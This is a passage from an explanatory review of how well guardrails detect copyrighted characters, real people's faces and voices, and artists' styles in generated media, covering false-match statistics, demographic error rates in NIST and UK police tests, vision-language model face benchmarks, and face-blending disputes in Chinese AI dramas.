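False positive rates in these studies depend heavily on the choice of negatives. Qwen2-VL-7B wrongly flagged 13% of its negatives when asked the original question, while Claude 3.5, also from 2024, apparently flagged nearly all of its negatives. A difference that large is more likely to come from the images and questions than from the models.

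Easy negative examples also inflate the measured accuracy of a prompt check. He et al. had a language model judge 200 written descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary prompts. It correctly flagged 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. But the researchers had chosen ordinary prompts that were unlikely to raise copyright issues, so the test did not include harmless prompts that resemble a character's description, such as a request for a cheerful plumber in overalls.

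### Less famous characters

These tests provide little evidence about how well the models recognize obscure characters. Papernotes reports that the tuned question from *COPYLENS* reached a kappa of 0.63 on characters that the search had not used, slightly better than on the original ones. However, the new characters included Superman, Darth Vader, Harry Potter and Hello Kitty, which the vision-language model had almost certainly learned about in training. The result therefore shows only that the question works for other famous characters. The 50 additional characters in He and colleagues' test were also famous, and included Bugs Bunny and Shrek.

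Hoag and colleagues deliberately included less famous subjects, but a language model with 8 billion parameters had suggested them, so none can be very obscure. In the detection test, they kept positive images only for subjects that had at least ten, so the 86% recall covers only 123 of the original 201 subjects. The other 78 were probably less famous on average, because Stable Diffusion would have drawn them less reliably and a web search would have found fewer images of them.

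In their study of generators, the detector found recognizable content 1.7 times as often for more famous subjects as for less famous ones. The researchers acknowledge that this may exaggerate the true difference, because the detector itself is probably better at recognizing famous subjects. If a generator draws a minor manga character accurately and the detector does not recognize her, the picture counts as containing nothing recognizable. A guardrail with the same weakness would let the picture through and still appear effective.

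Human labels have a similar weakness, because they depend on the labellers knowing the character. Xu, Wang and colleagues required their voters to know all five characters. People who know Batman are easy to find, but for a character known mainly to readers of one manga, researchers would have to recruit some of those readers or show the labellers official pictures.

*CopyJudge* (2025) gives the detector a reference picture and applies the legal test described earlier. With a reference to compare against, the detector depends less on what it learned in training. It also produces a similarity score, which allows an adjustable threshold, unlike a yes-or-no answer.

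A service could combine the two approaches by asking a vision-language model to name any character in the output, then fetching official pictures of that character for comparison. The comparison could catch some images wrongly identified as Mario, but not characters that the model failed to name.

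## How well can a system recognize a specific person's face or voice?

A real face changes with age, lighting and expression, and a stranger may have one very like it, whereas a cartoon character has an official design. Vision-language models also haven't learned to name most people from their faces. Specialized face recognizers, which companies developed for uses such as border control and police searches, work without names because they only compare one face with another.

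### From a picture to a match

A face recognition system first detects the face, then rotates and scales the picture until the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, which the system compares with the embedding of another face. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person so that it produces similar embeddings for the same person even when the pose and lighting differ.

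Verification checks a single claimed identity. If a user asks for an actor by name, a guardrail can compare the output only with photographs of that actor. But if the user asks for "a grey-haired film star in a dinner jacket", the guardrail has to search a gallery of known faces, which may correctly turn up no match.

In *Face Recognition*, a talk about the algorithms that the US standards institute NIST tests, Grother (2026) distinguishes two ways of running a face search. An investigator can set the similarity threshold to zero, look at the most similar candidates and decide whether any of them is right. An automatic system needs a higher threshold because nobody checks its answer. A guardrail that runs before the user sees the picture will usually have to be automatic.

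Face recognition algorithms have improved greatly. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Grother also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, then searched for it using other photographs of himself and ten algorithms. The portrait ranked first, with a high score, even when the search photograph showed his head turned 90 degrees. For one harder photograph, the portrait was not among the top 50 candidates.

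These are one man's pictures, but Grother also claims more generally that a search with a leading recent algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the gallery, the enrolled photograph is not too old, and the search image is of reasonable quality and free of manipulation. He adds exceptions, including twins and covered faces. Generated images arguably count as manipulated, so error rates measured on photographs may not apply to them.

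Low-quality pictures can also cause false matches. In an example from Grother, two different people received a high similarity score when one picture measured only 32 by 24 pixels. A generated crowd scene may contain dozens of faces about that size, so a detector should probably ignore faces that small.

### How false matches grow with the gallery

The earlier estimate for a gallery of 10,000 subjects follows from a general formula. Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that a comparison between two different people produces a match. An innocent face then has a chance of 1 − *f* of not matching one particular person. If the comparisons are independent, its chance of matching none of *N* enrolled people is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

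P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*fN*)

The approximation is very close when *f* is small, so the result depends almost entirely on the product *fN*.

| False match rate | 10,000 people | 1 million people | 12 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 11% |

If a system checks outputs against a hundred times as many people, its false match rate must be a hundred times lower to wrongly flag the same share of outputs. Raising the match threshold lowers that rate, but the system then misses more real matches. According to Biometric Update, NIST's default false match rate for one-to-one tests is one in a million. At that rate, an algorithm from Iris ID that ranked just above the middle of the field missed 1.08% of pairs showing the same person in a test on border photographs.

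The best algorithms do much better. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people enrolled in a gallery, while returning a match for only one in a thousand searches for people who weren't. If the gallery held 12 million people and the errors were independent, that would mean about one false match per 12 billion comparisons.

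### Twins and doppelgangers

The errors are not independent, because some faces resemble many others and some resemble hardly any. Suppose that *f* averages one in a million over all faces, but that a tenth of them have a rate of one in 100,000 and the rest have a rate of zero. In a gallery of a million people, each face in the first group would match about ten others. Only about 10% of all innocent faces would then produce a false match, instead of 63%. The average number of false matches per face is *fN*, or one, in both cases, but the formula gives far too low a risk for people whose faces resemble many others.

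Relatives are a more extreme case. According to Grother, about 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin and another 2.4% have a fraternal twin. He lists twins and siblings among the reasons different people sometimes get very high similarity scores in a gallery of 12 million police photographs. If one twin enrols to block pictures of herself, a detector may well block her sister's too. No threshold can separate the twins if their pictures are as similar to each other as two pictures of the same woman.

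The faces a generator produces depend on what users request, so they are not a random sample. Someone who asks for a young pop star will get a face that resembles enrolled pop stars more than an average face does, if only because the age, sex and styling are similar. A false match rate measured on random pairs of people would therefore be too low for such requests.

### Vision-language models as face recognizers

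A vision-language model can also compare two faces. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked 27 open models whether two pictures showed the same person. Each of the six main tests had 6,000 pairs, half of them true matches, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares the best vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, with two specialized recognizers, one trained on real faces and one on synthetic faces.

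| Test | Qwen2-VL-7B | Trained on real faces | Trained on synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photographs | 93.3% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Frontal against profile | 86.9% | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| Large differences in pose | 75.3% | 92.1% | 85.6% |
| Photographs 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% | 90.4% |
| Average of all six tests | 81.1% | 97.3% | 92.8% |

The gap was widest for photographs taken 30 years apart. A guardrail built on Qwen2-VL-7B might therefore recognize an actor as he looks today but miss a generated picture of him as a young man.

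Nine of the 27 models averaged between 49.5% and 50.4%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored exactly 50% on every test, presumably because it gave the same answer for every pair. Larger models did not always do better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3%, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 76.6%.

Even the best of these results are weak evidence of how well a model would search a large gallery. Each test had about 3,000 pairs of different people, far too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million. Many vision-language models also give similarity scores that are too coarse to reach such a rate. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) asked nine models for similarity scores instead of a yes or no, and only four gave scores fine enough to set a false match rate of 0.1%. One model used only two different scores.

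Engineers can compare the embeddings that a vision-language model computes from each picture instead of asking the model for an answer. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 41 models that had received no extra training on faces. At a 1% false match rate, the best model found 96.8% of true matches among ordinary web photographs. The best results fell to 64.5% for photographs taken five years apart and 21.2% for those taken 30 years apart. A 1% false match rate is also far too high for searching a gallery, since a person who isn't in a gallery of just 300 people would still have a 95% chance of matching someone in it.

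In this test, LLaVA-1.5-7B's embeddings found 91.7% of true matches on the same collection of web photographs where its yes-or-no answers had been no better than chance. Evidently, the embeddings contained much of the information needed to compare the faces, but the model did not use it in its answers.

### Famous and unknown faces

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a vision-language model tends to turn what it sees into words and compare the words, which works well only for things it can name. To test this on faces, they used an image generator to make new pictures of celebrities the models recognized and of invented people no model could know. The models then had to pick the matching face from four options.

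Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 84% of the time for celebrities and 66% for unknown people. The smallest model in the family scored 77% and 41%, where guessing would give 25%. Comparing the 8B model's internal representations directly raised accuracy on unknown people to 74%.

The celebrity pictures may also have been easier to match. The image generator had probably learned what the celebrities look like and could draw them consistently, whereas it had only one picture of each invented person. This would explain why even the internal comparison did better on celebrities, at 93%. Still, the results suggest that a reference photograph will help a vision-language model less when the person is private than when the person is a celebrity.

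Some models can recognize people but decline to name them. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about faces. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest score on matching high-resolution faces, at 78%, but scored only 28% on naming celebrities, where chance was 29%. Two open models scored 68.7% on the same task.

GPT-4o's low score probably reflects policy as well as ability. Narayan and colleagues found that it often declined to answer questions about age, gender and race because of its safety training, and they counted a missing answer as wrong. They don't say how often it declined to name celebrities. If it recognized celebrities as well as the best open models did, declining to answer about 59% of the questions would produce a score of 28%. Guessing on every question would produce nearly the same score. As with the refusal rates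 for protected text, we can't separate policy from ability using the score alone. A company using such a model as a detector would have to make sure the model was allowed to answer.

### Painted and stylized faces

Most face recognizers learn from photographs, but generators also produce oil paintings, cartoons and figurines. *ArtFace* (2025), a study of historical portraits, describes recognition in artworks as particularly difficult because few labelled examples exist, styles vary, and painters interpret their sitters. The researchers got better results by combining face recognizers adapted to paintings with a lightly retrained vision-language model, so some of the difficulty comes from the choice of training data.

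People can recognize stylized faces fairly well when they have photographs to choose from. In a test reported in *Exemplar-Based 3D Portrait Stylization* (2021), 29 participants tried to match 16 stylized 3D faces to the original photographs. Given five options, they were right 86.8% of the time, even though the four wrong photographs were the most similar ones in the collection. Recognizing a neighbour from a stylized face alone would be harder. The researchers also note that following a style more faithfully tends to lose some of the person's identity.

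Caricature may be an exception to that trade-off, because it exaggerates whatever distinguishes a face. Voters can instantly recognize a politician drawn with an enormous chin, even when the drawing's embedding is far from those of his photographs. A vision-language model that has seen many political cartoons might recognize caricatures better than a specialized recognizer, but the tests above don't measure this.

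### Faces that resemble someone by accident

A generator can also produce a face that unintentionally resembles a real person. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) studied nine collections of synthetic faces, which developers use to train recognizers without photographs of real people. They used five recognizers to search for the closest real photograph to each synthetic face, setting each recognizer's threshold so that 0.1% of pairs of different people would match in a standard test.

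In every collection, nearly all the synthetic faces matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,000 real photographs, even when the generator had never trained on them. The formula for gallery searches predicts this, because *fN* is 494, which makes the chance of finding no match essentially zero.

The formula failed on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs. With *fN* at 70, nearly every synthetic face should again have matched someone. At the same nominal false match rate, the recognizer EdgeFace matched 96–100% of the faces in each collection, but another, IResNet18, matched only 1–20%. The same threshold can evidently give very different false match rates on different sets of photographs, so a service would have to set its threshold using its own generator's outputs.

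To separate chance resemblance from copying, Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared synthetic faces with a natural baseline. For each synthetic face they took the similarity *s* to the closest real face, and for each real face they took the similarity *r* to the closest face of a different real person. Their measure is

scaled overlap = 100 × P(*s* > *r*)

for a randomly chosen *s* and *r*. A score of 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to one another. When the researchers averaged the pictures of each person before comparing, most scores were below 50. Three collections scored above it on photographs connected with their own generators, and the highest, CemiFace, reached 93. Five of the 55 pictures of each CemiFace identity were simply copies of real photographs, but the score was still 89 without them.

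People can catch some of a recognizer's false matches. For *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, an earlier study of six synthetic collections, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) inspected the highest-scoring pairs by eye and discarded pictures of children, pictures without a face and pairs that did not look like the same person. In all six collections, they also found synthetic faces that several observers unanimously agreed were taken from real training photographs. High similarity scores can therefore indicate real copying, but many are coincidental.

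At a false match rate of one in a million, an average face would match about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people by chance. Almost any generated face will therefore resemble some real person, so a useful detector has to test whether it resembles a particular person more closely than unrelated people usually do.

### Blended faces

Most of the synthetic faces in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' study were similar to several real people. The ten photographs most similar to each face usually showed six to eight different people, and in most collections one person dominated the list for fewer than 5% of the faces.

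A simple model shows why a blend can match everyone in it. Suppose that *k* people have unrelated embeddings of length 1 and that the blend's embedding is their average. Its cosine similarity to each person is then

cos = (1/*k*) / (1/√*k*) = 1/√*k*

In theory, a blended face's similarity to each person in it is 0.71 for two people, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten. EdgeFace's threshold in the study was about 0.23, so a blend of as many as 18 people could match all of them. Real blends won't match these figures exactly, but criminals already exploit the effect with passport photographs. Grother describes how an accomplice can apply for a passport with a morph, a single image that resembles two people, so that the other person can travel on the passport.

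Face blending has caused disputes in China, where studios now produce short dramas with AI-generated actors. 周 (2026), in *AI短剧频频被指“融脸”*, a report for Chinese national radio, describes Qihai, a model who objected to a drama that she said copied her face outright. Fans later kept sending her new characters with similar proportions and even her moles, but with slightly different details. The legal scholar Huang Yinxu told the reporter that a blended face can still infringe portrait rights if people can identify mainly one person in it, while a more thorough blend may not.

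### Voices

Voice recognition works in much the same way. The system finds the speech in a recording, measures how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time, and converts these measurements into a speaker embedding. Training gives recordings of the same speaker similar embeddings, whatever words they contain. The detector can compare a generated voice with one claimed speaker or search a gallery. As with faces, false matches become more likely as the gallery grows. With a false match rate of 1% and a gallery of 100 voice actors, a voice that belongs to none of them would have a 63% chance of matching at least one.

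Generated audio adds difficulties because a clip may last only a few seconds or have music over it, and a singer's voice can differ considerably from her speaking voice. Impressionists imitate famous people, and some people naturally sound like them, so a high similarity score does not establish that anyone cloned a recording. A detector for synthetic speech estimates whether a machine made the voice, so it wouldn't establish whose voice it is.

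There seem to be few published error rates for detectors that look for unauthorized voices in generated audio. NIST tests speaker recognition, but only through one-to-one comparisons. Listeners do much of the detecting. Li (2026) reports in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* that when the actress sued the operator of a Chinese short-drama app over her likeness, people posted clips of AI-generated characters who looked like her and of voices that sounded like hers. The clips show that some listeners noticed the resemblance, but not how many others would have.

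### Protecting people who are not famous

A detector cannot recognize a private person without a reference picture or recording. A vision-language model may recognize thousands of celebrities from its training, but it has probably never learned to connect a particular schoolteacher's face with her name. To block pictures of her, a service would need her or someone else to enrol her face.

Enrolling all 8 billion people would take only about 16 terabytes of storage, at the 2 kilobytes per embedding used in the earlier copy-detection example. But keeping the chance of a false match at 1% per search would require a false match rate of about one in 800 billion per comparison, which identical twins alone make impossible. At any achievable rate, a gallery of everyone would match practically every realistic generated face.

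A gallery of enrolled faces would also be a powerful surveillance tool. Whoever controlled it could identify strangers from a photograph, as people can already do to some extent with face search engines such as PimEyes. Deleting the photographs and keeping only the embeddings offers limited protection, because someone can use an embedding to search for the same face elsewhere. If an embedding leaks, the person can't change their face as they would a password. Those most at risk from fake pictures, such as someone hiding from a former partner, may have the strongest reasons not to enrol.

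The service also has to check the identity of anyone who enrols. Grother points out that pictures of faces are easy to steal from social media or company websites. Without a check, someone could enrol a rival's face to block legitimate pictures of that person, or enrol it as their own and then give permission to use it.

Face recognition raises a privacy problem even before anyone enrols, because developers trained many recognizers on photographs collected from the web without consent. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel note that the creators of several such collections have withdrawn them. Training on synthetic faces reduces the problem but does not remove it entirely, as the copied faces in their earlier study show. It also lowered average accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points in their 2025 benchmark.

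When a user uploads a photograph, a service can compare the output with it to check whether the output still shows the same person, without searching a gallery of known faces. This works equally well for a schoolteacher and a film star. But it doesn't identify the person, and the service would need some other way to establish consent.

### When people disagree about a likeness

Even if a private person found a generated character who looked like her, other people might not see the resemblance. 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门* (August 2026), published on a Chinese news site, describes such a dispute between a drama producer and an advertising actress in Beijing, whom it calls Ms Feng.

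In July Feng came across an AI-generated drama whose heroine seemed to have her mouth, nose, ears and face shape. In one scene, she said, strands of hair fell at the same angle as in portraits she had posted two years earlier on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. She then found that one of her WeChat contacts worked for the production company. She asked the company for the original prompts, and it refused.

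The drama's creator said she had never met Feng or seen her posts, and that the employee in question worked in another department. She had given her working files to the video platform, which she said found no infringement, but she would not publish them because the company considered them confidential. After Feng made the dispute public, the company sued her for damaging its reputation. It also gave the heroine a new face, saying the old one had attracted too much controversy.

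Viewers argued over whether the two women looked alike at all, and some accused Feng of seeking attention. She said that after reading the comments she no longer knew what she looked like. A face recognition system could have given the pair a similarity score, but the score would have depended on the system used, and someone would have had to choose the threshold for a match.

The two sides also disagreed about where the face came from, which resemblance alone cannot settle, because a chance lookalike and a lightly altered copy can have the same similarity score. In another case this year, the Beijing Internet Court examined how the producer of a short video had made a character. As 周 reports, the producer claimed that the resemblance was a coincidence, and the court asked it to generate the character again with the original prompts. The producer could not, and the court held it liable.

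Studios may also adjust faces to get past a detector. A man who makes AI dramas told the reporter covering Feng's case that clients sometimes ask for a face like a particular star's, and that they usually obtain permission before release. If the result is too close, he said, the software rejects it, so retouchers alter the features slightly. A stricter threshold would catch more of these altered faces but also block more people who happen to look like the star.

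## Do the errors fall more heavily on some groups of people?

A face detector can harm a group of people in two ways. If it tends to confuse West African women with one another, it will block innocent pictures of them by mistaking the women for an actress in its reference set. If it has no reference for a Nigerian film star, it will let through fake pictures of her while blocking similar pictures of an American star.

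Adding more people from a poorly covered group to a detector's gallery reduces missed matches for that group but can increase false ones. Suppose a gallery contains 90% of well-known American actors but only 30% of well-known Nigerian ones, and the detector finds 95% of the pictures of anyone enrolled. Its overall recall is about 86% for the Americans and 29% for the Nigerians. Tripling the number of Nigerian actors in the gallery would close that gap, but it would also roughly triple the rate at which innocent pictures of Nigerians are blocked, because false matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and background.

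### One threshold for two groups

A face recognition system usually applies the same threshold to everyone because, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains, it cannot adjust to the person in the picture. That can produce more errors for some groups than others, even if nobody intended it.

In an invented example, the highest score that an innocent picture (one that shows no enrolled person) gets against the gallery averages 0.50 for group A and 0.55 for group B. Pictures that do show an enrolled person average 0.75 in both groups. All scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.65, an innocent picture of someone from group A is flagged only if it scores at least three standard deviations above its group's average, compared with two for group B.

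| Threshold | A: innocent pictures flagged | B: innocent pictures flagged | A: real depictions missed | B: real depictions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 for everyone | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.65 for A, 0.70 for B | 0.13% | 0.13% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.70 for everyone | 0.003% | 0.13% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

With a single threshold of 0.65, group B gets about 17 times as many wrongful flags as group A. A separate threshold for group B removes that difference, but the detector then misses seven times as many real depictions of people in group B as in group A. The detector would also have to infer which group each face belongs to.

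Raising the threshold to 0.70 for everyone reduces wrongful flags in both groups, but the ratio between their rates grows from 17 to about 43. Because the ratio can get worse even when innocent users in both groups are wrongly flagged less often, it is important to report the rates too.

Real matches may also score higher in one group, which would give that group more wrongful flags but fewer misses. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites a study that found this pattern for African Americans in US police photographs.

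### NIST's measurements

In the best-known study of these differences, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

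In good-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as common for women as for men, and were also more common for children and the elderly. In US police photographs, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. However, several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and a few developers supplied search algorithms with no detectable differences in false positives between groups.

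A program that misjudges a Black woman's sex does not necessarily confuse her with another Black woman, although people often cite research on gender classification as evidence about face recognition. Grother and colleagues also point out that in many academic studies, researchers set a separate threshold for each group and compare only the misses, which hides differences in false positives. A service that uses one threshold for everyone would not get those results.

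The false positive rate also depends on which people are compared. In a US Department of Homeland Security study, false positives were about a hundred times as common between people of the same age, sex and race as between randomly paired people.

NIST now publishes results for newer algorithms as developers submit them. Its current search test uses about 858,000 photographs and a gallery of about 350,000 people, divided by sex and four regions of birth. In one example in its guide, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women.

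Part of that difference comes from the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 Eastern European and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur only within a group and become more likely in proportion to its size, the rates per comparison differ by

East Asian women: 200 × 27,994 / 94,115 ≈ 59

West African women: 19 × 27,994 / 10,675 ≈ 50

The algorithm would then be almost as likely to confuse two West African women with each other as two East Asian women, although the problem looks ten times worse for East Asian women in the search results. This calculation is rough because some people have several photographs in the gallery. NIST also notes that some search algorithms keep their false positive rate constant as the gallery grows, so the formula does not apply to them.

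### The UK police tests

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the threshold trade-off in real data. The laboratory tested the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. It photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 police photographs. The gallery had about 30,000 photographs from each of six groups, so unequal gallery sizes cannot explain the results.

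Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Once the laboratory applied a threshold, large differences appeared.

| Group | False positives at 0.8 | Misses at 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | Misses at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 9.9% |
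| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0% | 9.5% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman not in the gallery returned someone else. At 0.9, there were no false matches, but the algorithm missed 17% of the Black men in the gallery and only 1% of the Asian men. An average over all women or all Black people would have hidden much of the difference between these groups.

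The often-repeated claim that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women is based on the results at a threshold of 0.8 and is very imprecise. The standard error for white volunteers was as large as their false positive rate, as happens when one person accounts for all the false matches. The results at 0.75 are more informative. The rates were 38.5% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, a twelvefold difference. At 0.70, the difference was about fivefold. As in the invented example, the ratio grew as the threshold rose, while the rates fell for everyone.

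Each group's share of the wrong matches also depends on how often police search for people in that group. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top wrong matches and white men 4% when each group was equally common among the searches. When the laboratory adjusted the mix to match police arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. A company that only counted complaints about wrongly blocked pictures could similarly misjudge which group its errors were more likely to affect. White men might file the most complaints because users asked for more pictures of them, even if each picture of a Black woman was much more likely to be wrongly blocked.

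The laboratory then ran the replacement algorithm, from Idemia, on the same photographs. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports that a wide range of thresholds produced no errors of either kind in any group. Face recognition therefore does not always produce large differences between groups. But the laboratory used the same photographs both to find those thresholds and to measure the errors, and only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If 5% of Black women had a false match in such a gallery, a sample of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

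A test of live video had a similar problem. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), just three volunteers triggered all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. The laboratory called the system equitable at that setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but with so few alerts, even a large difference could have gone undetected. At a looser threshold of 40, the false positive rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women.

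Some police forces preferred a looser threshold because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. According to Briefly's repost of the article, police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision a month later. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

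The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that trained staff check every possible match and that the algorithm makes no decisions by itself. It also says that the setting police use finds more than 99% of people who are in the gallery. The laboratory's figures imply that this setting is a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences in false positives between groups were large. Cognitec has released versions newer than the one police use, and told Biometric Update that they significantly reduce bias.

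A company running a guardrail would have a different incentive, because raising the threshold for blocking a picture would please users, while the harm would fall on the people whose likenesses got through.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models also compare faces more accurately for some groups than for others. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested eight of the better open models on four sets of 6,000 pairs of photographs, grouped as African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Guessing would again score 50%. The table compares three of the models with two specialized recognizers.

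| Model | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 60.4% | 65.6% | 76.7% | 68.4% |
| Valley2 | 63.5% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 70.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.4% | 63.1% | 66.4% | 64.0% |
| Recognizer trained on real faces | 98.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Recognizer trained on synthetic faces | 88.3% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 78.0% |

All eight vision-language models did best on the Caucasian pairs, and seven did worst on the African ones. Qwen2-VL-7B, the best model in the general face tests, had the largest difference between groups, at 16 percentage points. InternVL3-8B had a smaller difference, but mainly because it did poorly on every group.

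These accuracies do not show which kind of harm a guardrail would cause. With equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs,

accuracy = 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate) / 2

Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy of 60.4% means that its two error rates for African faces add up to about 79%. A guardrail built on the model would block many innocent pictures of Black people if the model answered "yes" too readily, or leave Black people unprotected if it answered "no" too readily.

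Comparing two faces also does not test whether a model knows who someone is. A model might match two photographs of a Nigerian actor perfectly but not be able to name him. Hoag and colleagues compared generators using Eastern subjects, mainly from East and Southeast Asia, and Western subjects, mainly from North America and Europe. Their detector found recognizable subjects at similar rates in both groups, but it may not have recognized both equally well. If a generator drew Korean actors more accurately but the detector missed more of them, the two effects could cancel out. The grouping also provides no separate result for African or Latin American celebrities.

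### Why the errors differ

Poor image quality mainly causes misses. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists underexposed dark skin, overexposed fair skin, and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people as examples. In the 2019 study, Black people had the lowest miss rates in standardized police photographs, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates in hurried border photographs. This supports the view that image quality affects misses, although the time between photographs may also have differed. Image quality cannot explain most of the false positives, because large differences between groups remained in high-quality portraits.

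Greater facial similarity within some groups is a weak explanation for differences in error rates between populations, though similarity clearly matters for twins and other relatives. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, the algorithms developed in China should have had trouble with them too.

Training data explains that exception better, since developers in China probably trained on more East Asian faces. But Grother and colleagues did not examine the training data, and NIST called the connection only a possibility for further research. The developers could also have differed in other ways.

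Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's two recognizers provide somewhat more direct evidence. Both use the same type of neural network and were tested on the same pairs. The one trained on real faces did best on Caucasian pairs, while the one trained on synthetic faces did best on African pairs. The difficulty of the pairs cannot explain this difference, so the training must have affected it. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one network identically except for each group's share of the training data, then compare their errors at a fixed threshold.

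The higher false positive rate for women is harder to explain. NIST found it consistently in 2019 across algorithms and photo collections, including those from different countries. Training sets everywhere might contain too few women, or hair and make-up might affect the scores, but the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### From photographs to generated faces

Hoag and colleagues warn that their detector might perform differently depending on the race or gender of the person shown, but they leave testing this to future research. The NIST and police results cannot settle the question because they come from photographs of real people rather than generated images. Grother and colleagues also did not include photographs from the internet.

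Some of these differences will probably carry over to generated images more than others. Generators don't use cameras that underexpose dark skin, so misses caused by poor photography may become less common, unless the generator has learned to imitate those photographs. False positives are more likely to persist, because they occur even with excellent portraits. They could also become more common if a generator draws less varied faces for some groups. For example, if it gave most of its Vietnamese women nearly the same face, enrolling one actress who resembled that face could cause nearly all of them to be blocked.

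To measure this, researchers could ask several generators for pictures of unnamed people of different ages, sexes and regions, keeping the clothes, pose and setting the same. They would compare the pictures with a gallery containing equal numbers of people from each group, using one fixed threshold, to see how readily the detector confuses members of each group. Repeating the test with the gallery a service actually uses would show how often users' pictures get blocked.

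The sample has to be large if errors are rare. Researchers would need about 23,500 independent pictures per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference between 0.1% and 1%, they would need about 1,100. Generating 23,500 faces is much easier than recruiting 23,500 volunteers, and at a rate of 0.2% people would have to inspect only about 47 flagged pictures. But similar-looking faces provide less information than independent ones, so the real number might be considerably higher.

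To measure misses, researchers would need a second set of pictures depicting known people, made from their names or from reference photographs. They should choose people who are about equally famous in their own regions, and test a vision-language model with and without reference photographs. A miss without the photographs could mean that the model had never learned the person's name, while a miss with them would more likely mean that it could not match the face.

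People would then have to judge whether each picture resembled its subject. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that human face matching also varies with the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person shown. A panel of American raters might therefore miss a good likeness of a Nigerian actor that viewers in Lagos would recognize, so the test would count the detector's correct match as a mistake.

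## Can an artist's style be detected?

Many painters can share a style, so a style doesn't identify one person the way a face usually does. Researchers mostly get around this by starting from artists' names. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues define style in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as its colours, brushstrokes, composition and perspective. They chose this definition because it lets them label pictures automatically, and they acknowledge that others are possible.

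Style defined this way has no sharp boundary, because artists borrow from one another and change over their careers. Picasso's cubist paintings look more like Braque's than like Picasso's own early portraits. *DiffSim* (2024) points out that users of image generators can also combine a few example pictures with a text prompt to create entirely new styles, which may have no artist's name.

### Separating style from subject

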